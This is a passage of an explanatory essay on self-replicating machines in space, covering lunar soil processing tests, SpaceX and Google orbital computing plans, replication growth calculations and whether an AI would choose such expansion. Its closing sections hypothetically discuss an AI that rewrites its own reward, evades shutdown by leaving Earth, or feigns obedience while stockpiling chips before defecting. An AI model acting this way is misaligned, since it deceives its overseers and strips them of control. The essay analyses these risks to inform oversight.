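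The most relevant test for Ellery's scheme took place on Earth in 2020, when a group from the University of Glasgow, Metalysis and the European Space Agency applied the FFC process, which his scheme uses to turn oxides into metal, to imitation lunar soil. They removed 96% of the oxygen in about 50 hours, but detected only about a third of it as gas and attributed the rest to corrosion of the reactor. The metal came out as a mixture of alloys, including aluminium with iron and iron with silicon. A printer that needs pure iron or aluminium would therefore require another separation step, and a plant with this corrosion problem would have to keep making replacement reactor vessels.

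Other groups have used heat to process imitation lunar soil. In 2023 a NASA team melted some with a laser in a vacuum chamber and detected carbon monoxide, which needs a further step to extract the oxygen. The same year Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's space company, said it had made solar cells from imitation soil by melting it and passing a current through it to separate iron, silicon and aluminium. Making solar cells this way would matter a good deal for closure, since Borgue and Hein's probe has to import them, but the evidence is the company's own announcement.

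In all the soil tests, people provided soil that was already crushed and dry, and the laboratory provided the power, the reactor and its spare parts. The tests make the chemistry in the paper designs more credible, but they don't measure closure, because no published test seems to have used the product to build part of the plant that made it.

### Musk's first von Neumann machine

Elon Musk runs both SpaceX and Tesla, which is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus. In February 2026 he claimed that Optimus would be the first von Neumann machine, according to The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). In June Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, publicly asked whether SpaceX should build a von Neumann probe. Musk replied that "a legion of Optimi combined with solar panels" would be the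 first one.

The argument behind this is reasonable. A robot with human-like hands could in principle operate any machine that people can, and people using machines already make everything industry uses, including more machines. So if Optimus could do every job in the economy, the robots and industry together would have full closure.

But in that argument the whole of industry copies itself, and the robot is one component of it. A legion of robots with solar panels has labour and power but no mine, refinery or chip plant, and would have to build them with whatever tools it carried. Better robots would help a lot with assembly and repair, but they don't determine how small that set of tools could be. Musk's reported remarks included no parts list, and no robot has yet copied itself from raw materials, so the remarks are best read as a statement of ambition.

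Chips for the robots would come from Terafab, a plant that Musk announced in March 2026 and that would be built on Earth. Electrek (2026) puts its cost at $25 billion and describes two types of chip, one for Tesla's robots and vehicles and one for SpaceX's computers in orbit. SpaceX's disclosures describe only a general, non-binding framework with Tesla.

### SpaceX's lunar factories

SpaceX bought Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026. The company said in its announcement (reproduced in SatNow's *SpaceX Officially Announced the Acquisition of Elon Musk's Startup xAI*) that factories on the Moon could make satellites from lunar resources. A mass driver, an electromagnetic track that throws cargo into space without a rocket, would launch 500 to 1,000 terawatts' worth of these AI satellites a year. The Space Review quotes Musk as saying "We're actually going to have a mass driver on the Moon."

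*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) puts the average computing load of the first SpaceX computing satellite at about 120 kilowatts. At that size, 500 terawatts a year would require more than four billion satellites a year. Larger satellites would reduce the count but not the total power, which is over a hundred times the average output of the world's power stations.

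That summer, Musk told investors that robots would largely staff the lunar factories and that this would happen "faster than you think". In Scientific American's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science at Texas A&M University, didn't find the idea ludicrous. He argued that launching from the Moon would save fuel, which he called the most expensive part of a launch. His cost claim seems wrong for today's rockets, since propellant is a small part of the cost, though its share would rise if rockets became fully reusable. A better argument is that escaping the Moon takes only about a twentieth as much energy per kilogram as escaping Earth, and the Moon has no air to impede a mass driver.

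SpaceX is more careful when it writes for regulators. Its prospectus, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes the mass driver as something "we intend to build". According to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026), an earlier version of the filing warned that the company's lunar and orbital plans rely on unproven technologies and might never be profitable. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't much evidence that the plans will fail. The lack of any reported lunar hardware is better evidence that the plans are at an early stage.

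A lunar satellite factory would not necessarily be a replicator either. Ivliev says the long-range plan is to make solar panels and radiators on the Moon. Those parts are heavy, so the satellites could have high closure by mass even if the factory had none because all its furnaces and robots came from Earth. Such a factory would make satellites at a steady rate but never a second factory. It would still be valuable practice, since a replicator needs the same mining, refining and panel-making.

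### A million satellites

SpaceX's plan for computers in Earth orbit is further along. *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026), a February notice from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, describes the proposal. SpaceX asked to launch up to a million satellites at altitudes of 500 to 2,000 km, linked to one another by laser, and to be exempt from the usual deployment deadlines. The company had about 9,600 Starlink communications satellites in orbit at the end of March, so the new system would be roughly a hundred times larger.

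The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026), Amazon's satellite company Kuiper, its competitor Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the regulator to refuse. The objections included the risks of collisions, satellites failing to leave orbit, and injuries on the ground. SpaceX promised, among other things, to test each satellite at a low altitude before raising it.

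The approval has conditions. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports deployment milestones up to 2040, so the FCC evidently didn't give SpaceX all the freedom it had asked for. SpaceX loses the authorisation if it has no satellite operating by 25 November 2033. New Atlas also reports a maximum altitude of about 1,000 km, half of what the company requested. The approval doesn't mean the FCC found that the system will work or make money.

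Musk and SpaceX have given different dates for orbital computing to different audiences. Musk wrote in February that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Under the public roadmap that Ivliev summarises, SpaceX would be adding about a gigawatt of orbital computing a year by the end of 2027. In the prospectus, SpaceX expects to begin deploying the satellites "as early as 2028". Ivliev thinks the plans show that companies are seriously pursuing the building blocks of an automated space industry, but he calls the targets ambitions and "not validated engineering outcomes".

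Enthusiasm for the idea far exceeds what has been built. A podcast host said Google's co-founder Larry Page had predicted that 99.999% of computing could end up in space, and in November Musk endorsed the prediction. IBTimes UK's *'This Is One of Them'* points out that the host had heard this secondhand and had no recording of Page saying it. Another guest on the podcast, the investor Martin Casado, attributed the interest in orbit to local opposition that makes data centres hard to build in the United States.

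### What Google has tested

Google has run an AI model on its own chips in orbit. It announced Project Suncatcher in November 2025. Via Satellite's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025) reports that Google had concluded that neither basic physics nor cost ruled out AI computing in space. Engineering problems remained with cooling, communication with the ground and reliability. Planet, a satellite company, agreed to build and operate the prototypes for the next step, which Google called a "learning mission".

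The first prototype launched on a SpaceX rocket on 1 October 2026. After several weeks of checks, engineers sent a prompt to Gemma 4, a Google language model installed before launch, and it returned a haiku about being in space. Mediasat's *Google gets its first AI response from orbit* (2026) reports Google's claim that this was the first AI response in orbit from a data-centre-class TPU, Google's own type of AI chip. A start-up called Starcloud had already run a language model in orbit in 2025, but on an Nvidia chip.

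Power is the main limit. Business Today's *Google’s AI satellite sends first poem from space using onboard chip* reports that the satellite carries four of the chips but generates only a kilowatt, enough to run one chip for about 20 minutes at a time. The 18 square metres of solar cells on Borgue and Hein's small asteroid probe would also yield about a kilowatt in the middle of the asteroid belt, if they convert 30% of the sunlight. Any chips on board would have to share that power with mining and printing.

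Radiation matters even more for a probe that carries its chips from Earth. In a ground test, Google exposed its chips to a proton beam, giving them a larger dose than they would receive on a five-year mission. The results suggested that radiation affects running a trained model less than training one. The prototype has not yet produced data on how well the chips last. Even a good result might not apply to an asteroid probe, which would lack the partial protection that Earth's magnetic field gives low orbits. Google plans to fly two more satellites in 2027, with more power and a laser link between them.

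### Why orbital computing is not replication

Factories on Earth make every chip, solar panel and radiator in these systems, and rockets carry them to orbit. The satellites supply none of their own mass, parts or manufacturing processes, so their closure is zero in all three. They get their energy from sunlight, but so do ordinary solar-powered devices that cannot copy themselves.

Keeping a million satellites in orbit would take 200,000 new ones a year, or nearly 550 a day, if each lasted five years, about the design life of a Starlink satellite. If launches stopped, the system would shrink to almost nothing within a decade. An AI running on the satellites would depend on Earth's chip plants at least as much as one in a data centre in Texas. It would also depend on launch pads, and its hardware would be harder to repair.

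Orbital computing is still relevant to the case for a probe because it tests whether chips made on Earth survive in space and gives companies a reason to build large, cheap rockets. SpaceX has designed its Starship rocket to lift more than 100 tonnes into low orbit, about the mass of the NASA group's seed factory, although it would need refuelling flights to carry that load to the Moon. If Starship works as planned, launching a seed factory may no longer be the main difficulty.

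### The demonstrations that would have to come next

Each of these steps depends on the ones before it, apart from local chips, which could come earlier.

1. **Soil to part.** A plant takes in imitation soil at one end and delivers a usable metal part at the other, with nobody handling the material in between. The separate stages exist, but the 2020 test stopped at mixed alloys.
2. **A working motor.** The same plant makes the wire, insulation, magnets and steel for a motor, and the motor then drives one of the plant's own machines.
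3. **Self-repair.** The plant replaces its own worn parts for months, including parts of its furnaces and printers. This would also provide the first real measurements of how fast such machinery wears out.
4. **A first copy on Earth.** A factory builds everything except its chips and a published list of other imports, and assembles the result without human hands. That would give a measured closure and a measured replication time, neither of which exists for any design.
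5. **A copy of the copy.** The second factory builds a third. A copy can look complete and still have a worn cutting tool, or a part just outside its tolerance, that stops it reproducing.
6. **The same on the Moon or an asteroid.** Real soil, vacuum and low gravity replace laboratory conditions. Operators on Earth could still correct mistakes by radio.
7. **Local chips.** A factory makes its own controllers, even crude ones, along with the equipment that makes them.
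8. **No help from Earth.** The factory repeats the whole cycle over several generations without instructions or deliveries.

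## Calculations of how fast replicators could grow in the solar system

Every growth calculation has to assume a replication time, but the calculations can still show which assumptions matter. The results depend heavily on replication time, imported parts and breakdowns, and very little on the mass of the seed.

### Doubling

Suppose a seed of mass M₀ takes a time T to make one complete copy, after which both machines carry on copying. There are two machines after T, four after 2T, and 2ⁿ after n rounds. A time t contains t/T rounds, so the total mass is

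M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

and the time needed to reach a mass M is

t = T × log₂(M/M₀).

The formula assumes that nothing breaks, feedstock never runs out, T stays constant, and a copy does no work until it is finished. If every new drill and furnace started working immediately, the mass would double in about 0.69T.

The mass of the asteroid belt is a convenient endpoint for calculating growth. It is about 2.4 × 10²¹ kg, according to a Wikipedia figure quoted in the blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*. A 100-tonne (10⁵ kg) seed like the NASA group's would have to grow by a factor of 2.4 × 10¹⁶ to reach that mass, which takes about 54 doublings. That is about 54 years if the doubling time T is one year, or 272 years if T is five years.

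| Seed | Doublings to match the belt | Years if T = 1 | Years if T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 grams | 76 | 76 | 380 |
| 70 kg | 65 | 65 | 324 |
| 100 tonnes | 54 | 54 | 272 |
| 10,000 tonnes | 48 | 48 | 239 |

A seed ten times heavier saves only 3.3 doublings, but if T is five times longer, so is the whole process. With the 1,000-year generations of Freitas's starship, the 100-tonne seed would need 54,000 years. The exact mass of the belt also matters little. Ellery's estimate of about a thousandth of the Earth's mass is two and a half times the figure above, but adds only 1.3 doublings.

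If the machines doubled every year, nearly all the growth would come at the end. After 44 years they would still amount to less than a thousandth of the asteroid belt's mass, but they would take over the rest in the next decade or so.

### What imported parts do to growth

If a fraction f of each copy's mass must be imported, S tonnes of imports are enough to build S/f tonnes of new machines. At 30%, roughly the share that Borgue and Hein estimate for their small probe, 100 tonnes of imports are enough for about 333 tonnes of machines. At 1%, they are enough for 10,000 tonnes.

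Starting from a 100-tonne seed, the first case allows just over two doublings and the second between six and seven. With yearly doubling, even the factory that makes 99% of its own mass would stop growing within seven years, at 10,000 tonnes. That is more than 20 times the mass of the International Space Station, so the seed would still have been a very good investment, but the factory would be nowhere near taking over the asteroid belt.

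Regular deliveries don't restore exponential growth unless they grow exponentially too. Suppose Earth sends 100 tonnes of parts a year and f is 1%. The machines can double yearly until they weigh about 10,000 tonnes, when building another 10,000 tonnes uses the whole year's delivery. After that they add 10,000 tonnes a year, and matching the belt's mass would take about 240 trillion years. Even if imports made up only a millionth of each copy, turning the whole belt into machines would take 2.4 trillion tonnes of imports.

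Probes that can't make their own chips can multiply only as fast as their chip supply grows. That supply could come from a chip plant on the Moon instead of from Earth, provided that the machines could also build more chip plants.

### Taking Mercury apart

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), which describes how a civilisation could collect enough energy to launch probes to other galaxies by dismantling Mercury and turning it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. Power from the collectors would be used to lift more rock off the planet, and that rock would be made into more collectors, which would supply more power.

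They make five assumptions:

1. The collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch to Mercury as usable power.
2. The process starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the surface.
3. A tenth of the power lifts material into space, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes on processing or is wasted.
4. Turning a load of rock into working collectors in the right orbit takes five years.
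5. Half of the planet is suitable material.

In the first round, sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9.2 kilowatts per square metre, so the starting panels catch 9.2 gigawatts. About 0.3 gigawatts of this goes into lifting rock, enough to launch 34 kg a second, or about 5 million tonnes in five years. Armstrong and Sandberg assume collectors weigh 3.92 kg per square metre, so half of this rock makes about 680 square kilometres of them. In their full calculation, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

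Of the five details, the five-year processing delay matters most. In a simplified version of the feedback loop, which keeps Mercury's gravity constant, the job takes about 36 years. Halving the delay cuts this to about 20 years. Doubling the share of power used for lifting only cuts it to about 31, and starting with ten times as many panels saves a little over two years. Armstrong and Sandberg think the details don't matter much as long as the feedback loop works, which is right if the question is whether the job takes decades or millennia.

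The calculation also makes a bigger assumption that isn't on the list, which is that only power limits the launches. The diggers, mass drivers and factories would have to multiply along with the collectors, but the calculation doesn't count their mass or the time needed to build them. Armstrong and Sandberg cover this with a general premise that machines can do any task that people can do, including building new factories. Because the 31-year figure depends on self-replication working, it can't be evidence that self-replication will work.

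Heat is a more concrete objection. By the end, a large fraction of the Sun's output would be going to one small planet. *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if the Sun's entire output turned into heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away. No known solid survives much above 4,000 kelvin, and Mercury's rock and iron melt at around 2,000. If the surface has to stay below 2,000 kelvin, and lifting material produces as much heat as useful work, supplying the 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules needed to pull the planet apart would take about 850 years.

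But the swarm may not need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors contain enough metal for a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick, and they suggest that a much thinner film on struts would do. If the collectors were 100 times lighter, the builders would need to remove only 1% of Mercury, which would take about 1.7% of the energy needed to dismantle all of it. The same heat limit would allow that in about 14 years. So the objection seems to rule out dismantling all of Mercury in 31 years, but not building a swarm of very light collectors on a similar timescale.

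### Growth models for whole industries

Two other models start from existing industry and estimate how fast it could expand. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016), by a NASA group, proposes a way to avoid landing a complete 100-tonne replicator on the Moon. The plan begins with about 8 tonnes of equipment that can't copy itself. This equipment builds a second generation that is 2.5 times heavier for the same work because it is made of crude lunar alloys. Each later generation is more capable, and Earth supplies a shrinking share of the electronics until the sixth generation makes everything.

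In the fast version, a total of 41 tonnes is landed from Earth, and the Moon ends up with 40,000 tonnes of equipment and as many as 100,000 humanoid robots. In the slow version, which runs the factories at half speed, 12 tonnes are landed and the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 robots. Halving the speed makes the final industry over 200 times smaller, as expected with T in the exponent. If the lunar factories never make their own chips, the mass needed from Earth grows exponentially, as in the import calculation above.

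The model's weakest assumption is how fast the machines make parts. It assumes 0.5 kg an hour per 3D printer, but Metzger and colleagues report that commercial printers of the time made only 0.10 to 0.15 kg. At that speed, a generation could take ten years instead of two. Adding printers helps only up to a point, because the printers have to print each other. They put the resulting minimum time at about three months for a 300 kg printer making 0.1 kg an hour for 70% of the time, though those figures give nearly six months. To speed up production, they propose printing moulds and casting most parts, which they expect to reach 1 kg an hour.

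An extrapolation from the model assumes that the industry triples every year after leaving the Moon. Its energy use would then pass that of the United States in 11 years and be about a million times greater 12 years later. The model stops long before this, so the tripling is an assumption about an industry nobody has designed. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) argues for the same strategy and allows several decades just to establish the industry.

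In *The Industrial Explosion*, which they call a rough research note, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how quickly robot factories on Earth could double in number once AI can do all the thinking. Their first estimate starts from American manufacturing, which each year adds value equal to about half the value of its buildings and equipment. That suggests a doubling time of two years, which they shorten because AI should run the factories better. Their second estimate is based on how soon a $100,000 humanoid robot could pay for itself. Working day and night, it might do $240,000 worth of labour a year, which gives five months, but they lengthen this because building new factories in a hurry is expensive. They settle on a doubling time of roughly a year, although they write "a few years" in one passage of their appendix.

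Both estimates are in dollars, and the first leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories. In Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, accounts for these suppliers better by using input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. He also gets a doubling time of roughly a year if labour is free, which makes that figure more credible for an automated economy on Earth. A probe on an asteroid has no such economy around it, so its first doublings could take much longer.

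Davidson and Hadshar also expect T to shrink, because products get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. They guess that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings of the robot population. If T started at a year and halved after every three doublings until it reached a week, the 54 doublings above would take less than seven years, compared with 54 years if T stayed at a year.

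*The industrial explosion*, the forum version of the note, bases its upper limit on growth, a doubling time of days or weeks, on animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. A commenter objected that evolution needn't have found the fastest possible design, so machines might do better. That may be true, but flies and rats eat food that other organisms have already made, an advantage that a probe lacks. Lichens, which live on bare rock, often grow only a few millimetres a year.

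Actual production of most types of robot is growing more slowly than any of these estimates. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives an average doubling time of about three years. Humanoid output has been doubling every six months from a small base, and reached about 16,000 in 2025. The supply of one component, a high-precision gearbox, currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year. People still do most of this work, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast robots could build robots, but the gearbox is an example of how a shortage of one part can limit overall production.

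### Energy, travel and scarce elements

T can't be less than e/p, where e is the energy in joules needed to build a kilogram of machine and p is the power in watts that each kilogram of existing machine supplies. The NASA lunar factory needed 1.7 megawatts to make 100 tonnes a year, which is about 540 megajoules per kilogram built, or 17 watts per kilogram of factory.

In the middle of the asteroid belt, sunlight provides about 190 watts per square metre, so solar cells that convert 30% of it yield about 56 watts. A factory that doubles yearly would need about a third of a square metre of cells per kilogram of its mass, which seems manageable. Doubling weekly would take 16 square metres per kilogram. Even if the factory consisted entirely of solar cells, each square metre would have to weigh less than 63 grams, which is lighter than office paper. Weekly doubling would be harder still near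 Jupiter, where Borgue and Hein put sunlight at 50 watts per square metre. It would probably require manufacturing that uses far less energy, or moving closer to the Sun. On the Moon, night also limits growth. When Metzger and colleagues cut the time their modelled factories had sunlight from 70% to 40%, growth fell by more than a factor of ten.

Waste heat is less of a problem for asteroids than for Mercury, because many small bodies have far more surface per kilogram than one planet. But the asteroids are far apart. A fuel-saving trip between two orbits in the belt takes about half an orbit, a little over two years, plus any wait for the two bodies to line up. If every copy had to make a two-year trip after a one-year build, T would be about three years and the 54 doublings would take about 163 years.

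Most copies wouldn't have to travel, though. An asteroid one kilometre across weighs about a billion tonnes, enough for 23 doublings of a 100-tonne seed if all of it were usable. Not all of it would be, because metal and water tend to be in different places, so even a stationary factory would depend on cargo. Moving cargo is slow and takes a lot of propellant. In Metzger and colleagues' plan, sending 72 tonnes of equipment from the Moon to the asteroid belt takes about 1,400 tonnes.

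Scarce elements mostly limit how large the population can get. The NASA factory had to dig 45 kg of soil for each kilogram of machine. If asteroids gave the same yield, the final mass of machines would be about 45 times smaller than if all the rock were usable. The belt would run out 5.5 doublings sooner, or five to six years sooner at yearly doubling. Scarcity also slows growth when the factory has to process more rock for each copy. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that shortages would stop growth on Earth, since industries have always found substitutes or better ways of mining. That argument applies only to machines that can change their design, because a probe with a fixed design that needs cobalt can't switch to another element.

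### When copying outpaces loss

Breakdowns determine whether there is any growth at all. Suppose that in each period T a fraction q of the probes survive, and each probe produces on average s copies that reach an asteroid and start work. The population then changes by a factor of q + s per period, so

N(t) = N₀ × (q + s)^(t/T)

The population grows only if q + s is greater than 1, meaning that new working copies outnumber losses. When q and s both equal 1, this is the doubling formula. If 80% of probes survive each period and an average of one working copy is added for every two probes present at the start (q = 0.8, s = 0.5), the population grows by a factor of 1.3 per period and takes 2.6 periods to double instead of one. If both values are below 0.5, the population dies out.

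Slow copying makes this condition harder to meet, because more probes fail before they finish. If 10% of probes fail each year, s has to exceed 0.1 when replication takes one year, 0.41 when it takes five years, and 0.65 when it takes ten. Metzger and colleagues assume a stricter case, in which most equipment is retired after each generation. That makes q close to zero, so every set of machines has to build more than one successor.

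Nobody has good values for q or s. Ellery thinks failures in transit, in gaining a foothold and in production are unlikely to stop the spread of probes, but he gives no numbers for them. Solar collectors can also fail by colliding. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) describes work by the astronomer Brian Lacki on swarms around stars, which need orbits tilted at many different angles to catch light going in every direction. These orbits cross, so collectors that lose their steering can hit others, and the debris can hit more.

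Average growth rates also leave out the risk that the population dies out while it is still small. With q = 0.8 and s = 0.5, the population grows by 30% per period on average, but if failures are independent, a line that starts from a single probe has a 25% chance of dying out. With four separate seeds, the chance that every line dies out falls to 0.4%. So although making the seed heavier gains little, sending several could make a large difference, unless they all share the same design fault.

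## Arguments about whether an AI would choose to expand this way

No AI has ever had to choose whether to launch a self-replicating seed, so there are only arguments about what one would do. Many come from an old debate about whether extraterrestrials would send self-replicating probes to other stars, and several of those lead to different conclusions when applied to the asteroid belt.

### Why many different goals call for more resources

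In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, including protecting themselves and getting more resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014) and called it instrumental convergence. An AI with the goal of proving theorems and an AI with the goal of curing diseases can both do more with extra matter and energy. Both fail if someone destroys them, so both have a use for backup copies.

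Bostrom thought an AI might have reason to expand even if it cared only about what happens on Earth. It could use resources from elsewhere to run computers that plan for Earth, or to build defences around it. He also pointed out that one successful self-replicating probe would be enough to start the expansion, so the extra resources wouldn't have to be very valuable to justify building one.

The journey would be easier for an AI than for people, because its machines need no air or food and can switch off for years while they wait for an asteroid to come within reach. *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (Wiley, 2011) adds that a civilisation of computers wouldn't have to explore first and settle later, because the settlers could travel in the probe as software.

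*Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (Centauri Dreams, 2026) recounts that Tipler expected the builders to pay only for the first few probes. Suppose designing and launching the first probe costs $100 billion. After 20 doublings there are about a million probes, so the initial cost comes to roughly $100,000 each, and after 30 doublings it is about $100. But the builders avoid paying for later probes only if the copies need no parts from Earth. Borgue and Hein's small probe needs 23 kg of such parts per copy, so a million copies would need 23,000 tonnes.

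*Physics Today* printed readers' replies to Tipler in March 1982, under the heading *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. The astronomer Frank Drake objected to "the readiness to assume the possible to be the inevitable". He doubted that anyone would pay for a mission with an uncertain result 100,000 years away, and said the longest wait he would dare to propose was about 100 years. Expansion through the asteroid belt could fit within that limit, since 54 yearly doublings would match the belt's mass.

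If a starship takes 1,000 years to produce its first copy, someone who discounts the future at 1% a year values that copy at about a twenty-thousandth of a probe today. But if probes in the solar system double every year, and twice as many are worth twice as much, the growth outweighs any discount rate below 100%. An AI would therefore not need superhuman patience to find expansion through the solar system attractive, provided that replication was that fast.

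### Whether a particular AI would act on this

An AI might not try to get more resources even if they would be useful to it. A system that schedules operations for a hospital has no use for material from an asteroid. Even an AI with a very ambitious goal would choose to expand through the solar system only if it planned decades ahead, expected the probes to work, and had no easier way to achieve its goal. Omohundro and Bostrom reasoned about an idealised agent that pursues its goals consistently over long periods. How closely a real AI resembles that agent is an empirical question, and depends on how its developers built and trained it.

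An AI with a modest goal might have no reason to launch probes. If it wants to make exactly a million of something, it might keep adding checks, guards and backups long after it had probably finished, because each one makes success slightly more certain. Launching probes would help only if it also increased that certainty. If the AI is already 99.99% sure of success, and there is a one in a thousand chance that the probes will make it fail, launching them lowers its chance of success.

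An AI might also lose its reason to expand if it learned to reward itself directly. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Science Fiction and the Probe* (2012) posted an essay by David Eubanks about a robot that mines asteroids and gets an internal reward for doing it well. The robot keeps upgrading itself until it learns to write a high score into its own reward system. After that, it no longer needs to mine anything. Omohundro expected AIs to protect themselves against this kind of self-deception. A robot that rewarded itself this way would still need power and protection for its circuits, but one well-defended site might provide both.

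Instrumental convergence is a good reason to take the possibility of such expansion seriously, especially for AIs with open-ended goals, but it doesn't give a probability that any particular AI would launch probes.

### Acting for people or against them

An AI that launches probes on human instructions doesn't need to want resources itself. Its owners might want metals, computing power or a lead over another country, and SpaceX's lunar plans suggest that at least one company already has such ambitions. Owners would also have reasons to be cautious, since investors want returns they can spend on Earth and governments would want to know who pays if the machines damage someone else's property. Owners could require approval before the probes build each new generation, or keep control of a part the probes can't make. Both precautions slow growth, so an owner who feared losing a race might abandon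 them.

Ellery thinks people have only a short time to develop space technology, because a superintelligent AI able to act in the physical world could compete with humanity for resources. He considers self-replication the fastest way to build up that technology. But he also says that a self-replicating probe needs a capable AI, which its builders must constrain so that it does no harm. If they don't know how to do that, building the probe quickly adds to the danger.

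Ellery also cites Bostrom's 2003 estimate that about 10¹⁴ potential human lives are lost for each second of delay in colonising our supercluster of galaxies. But Bostrom also calculated that reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. An AI that served people who accepted his reasoning would have little reason to rush.

An AI acting against its instructions has a stronger motive to leave Earth, because people there can cut the power to its computers or switch them off. Leaving would also be harder, and a secret launch seems unlikely because building and launching a 100-tonne seed would involve many suppliers and a very visible rocket. The AI could more easily run an approved mining project and stop following its instructions later.

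As long as the machines needed chips from Earth, an AI that rebelled openly would soon have to stop expanding. It would do better to appear obedient until it had stockpiled enough chips or could make its own. People who wanted to keep control would therefore have to watch the stockpile as well as the AI's behaviour.

### What else it could do

The probe would also have to serve the AI's goals better than the alternatives. If the goal is to have backups, a handful of copies would probably be enough. If six sites each have an independent 10% chance of being destroyed over a century, the chance of losing all six is one in a million. Doubling the number of sites dozens of times would add almost no protection, and extra copies wouldn't fix a design fault they all shared.

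An AI that wants to explore could build its probes at home. A reader of Centauri Dreams' *Why Fill a Galaxy with Self-Reproducing Probes?* (2022) suggested doing all the copying under controlled conditions in the home system, then sending out probes that can't copy themselves. In the solar system, a factory that launched one small probe a day would launch 10,000 in about 27 years. That would be plenty for a survey, though they would make up only a tiny fraction of the belt's mass.

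The main alternative to self-replicating probes for gathering matter and energy is a large factory that keeps adding machines to itself. A single asteroid can supply material for many doublings, so the AI could grow exponentially in one place, where it could watch everything, without creating independent decision-makers. Another reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that self-replicating machines needn't be intelligent. Simple machines wouldn't plot against their maker, although they could still malfunction. A single factory's local metals and sunlight are limited, so the AI would eventually need more sites, but it could put off that decision for years.

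With remote-controlled robots, the AI could keep even more of the thinking in one place. A radio signal from Earth takes a little over a second to reach the Moon, a delay that is awkward but manageable for many jobs. A signal takes roughly 15 to 30 minutes to reach the middle of the asteroid belt, so a robot there would need to handle a slipping drill or a jammed hatch by itself. The AI could still make the important decisions centrally, including whether to build another factory. This arrangement is easy to supervise, but an enemy could stop the whole expansion by destroying or jamming the central station.

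An AI that needs results soon has good reason to stay near Earth, which already has chip plants, power stations and repair workshops. The world makes nearly two billion tonnes of steel a year. A 100-tonne self-replicating seed that doubled every year would take about 24 years to match the mass of one year's output, and industry on Earth could keep growing during that time. Industry on Earth would eventually reach limits, since the planet intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Those limits would hardly matter to an AI that needs more computing next year, but they would matter to one planning several decades ahead.

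Self-replicating probes look best for an AI that wants an enormous amount of matter and energy, can wait decades for it, and can't rely on Earth to cooperate. For most other purposes, a few factories or ordinary probes would provide much of the benefit with less risk.

### Whether the first to launch would win

Ellery argues that the first civilisation to colonise the Galaxy would get access to its resources without competition, and that conflict over resources would eventually leave the most advanced one in sole control. Applied to the solar system, this suggests a race in which a short delay could mean permanent defeat. Exponential growth supports part of that claim. If two parties launch equal seeds with the same replication time T, and the first has a lead of L years, it stays ahead by a factor of

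2^(L/T).

If two parties' probes both double in number every year, a one-year lead gives the first party two-thirds of the belt by the time the material runs out, and a ten-year lead gives it 99.9%.

The result changes if the second party has a faster design. Let the first party's replication time be T₁ and the second's be a shorter time T₂. The second party catches up

L × T₁ / (T₁ − T₂)

years after the first launch. If the leader doubles every year and a rival starts ten years later with a replication time of 0.8 years, the rival catches up after 50 years. At that point more than 90% of the belt is still untouched, and the rival ends up with over 60% of it. But if the rival's time is 0.9 years, it would need 100 years to catch up, and the belt would run out long before then.

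A latecomer could learn from the leader's mistakes, so a 20% improvement in ten years seems plausible. It could also launch more seeds. About a thousand would erase a ten-year lead at once, though at enormous expense. The leader could improve its design too, so nobody can tell from the exponential curve alone who would win.

Having more machines also wouldn't be enough for the leader to keep others out. After ten years of perfect doubling, it would have about a thousand seeds' worth of machinery, or 100,000 tonnes, roughly the mass of a large aircraft carrier. The belt has more than a million asteroids over a kilometre across, so nearly all of them would still be free. To exclude rivals at that stage, the leader would have to attack them or persuade them to respect its claims.

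Metal near Mars or Jupiter wouldn't by itself give the leader in this expansion power over rivals on Earth. The leader would have to turn it into something that matters there. Computing is a plausible candidate, because results can be sent home by radio and could speed up research on weapons, medicine or better probes. But it would require huge numbers of chips, which are the hardest parts to make in space. Without them, the leader would have fairly little influence on Earth, even if it could build everything else. If it could make chips too, it could become very powerful, and its lead might then be hard to reverse.

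Fear of losing could still start a race. Ellery argues that civilisations meeting for the first time would attack, because they would be in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. His argument assumes a single encounter between strangers. Governments, companies and AIs in one solar system can talk, inspect each other's launches and retaliate later, so they have a better chance of agreeing to wait. Agreement would be much harder if they believed that even a small head start would decide the outcome.

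### Sagan, Tipler and the one exception

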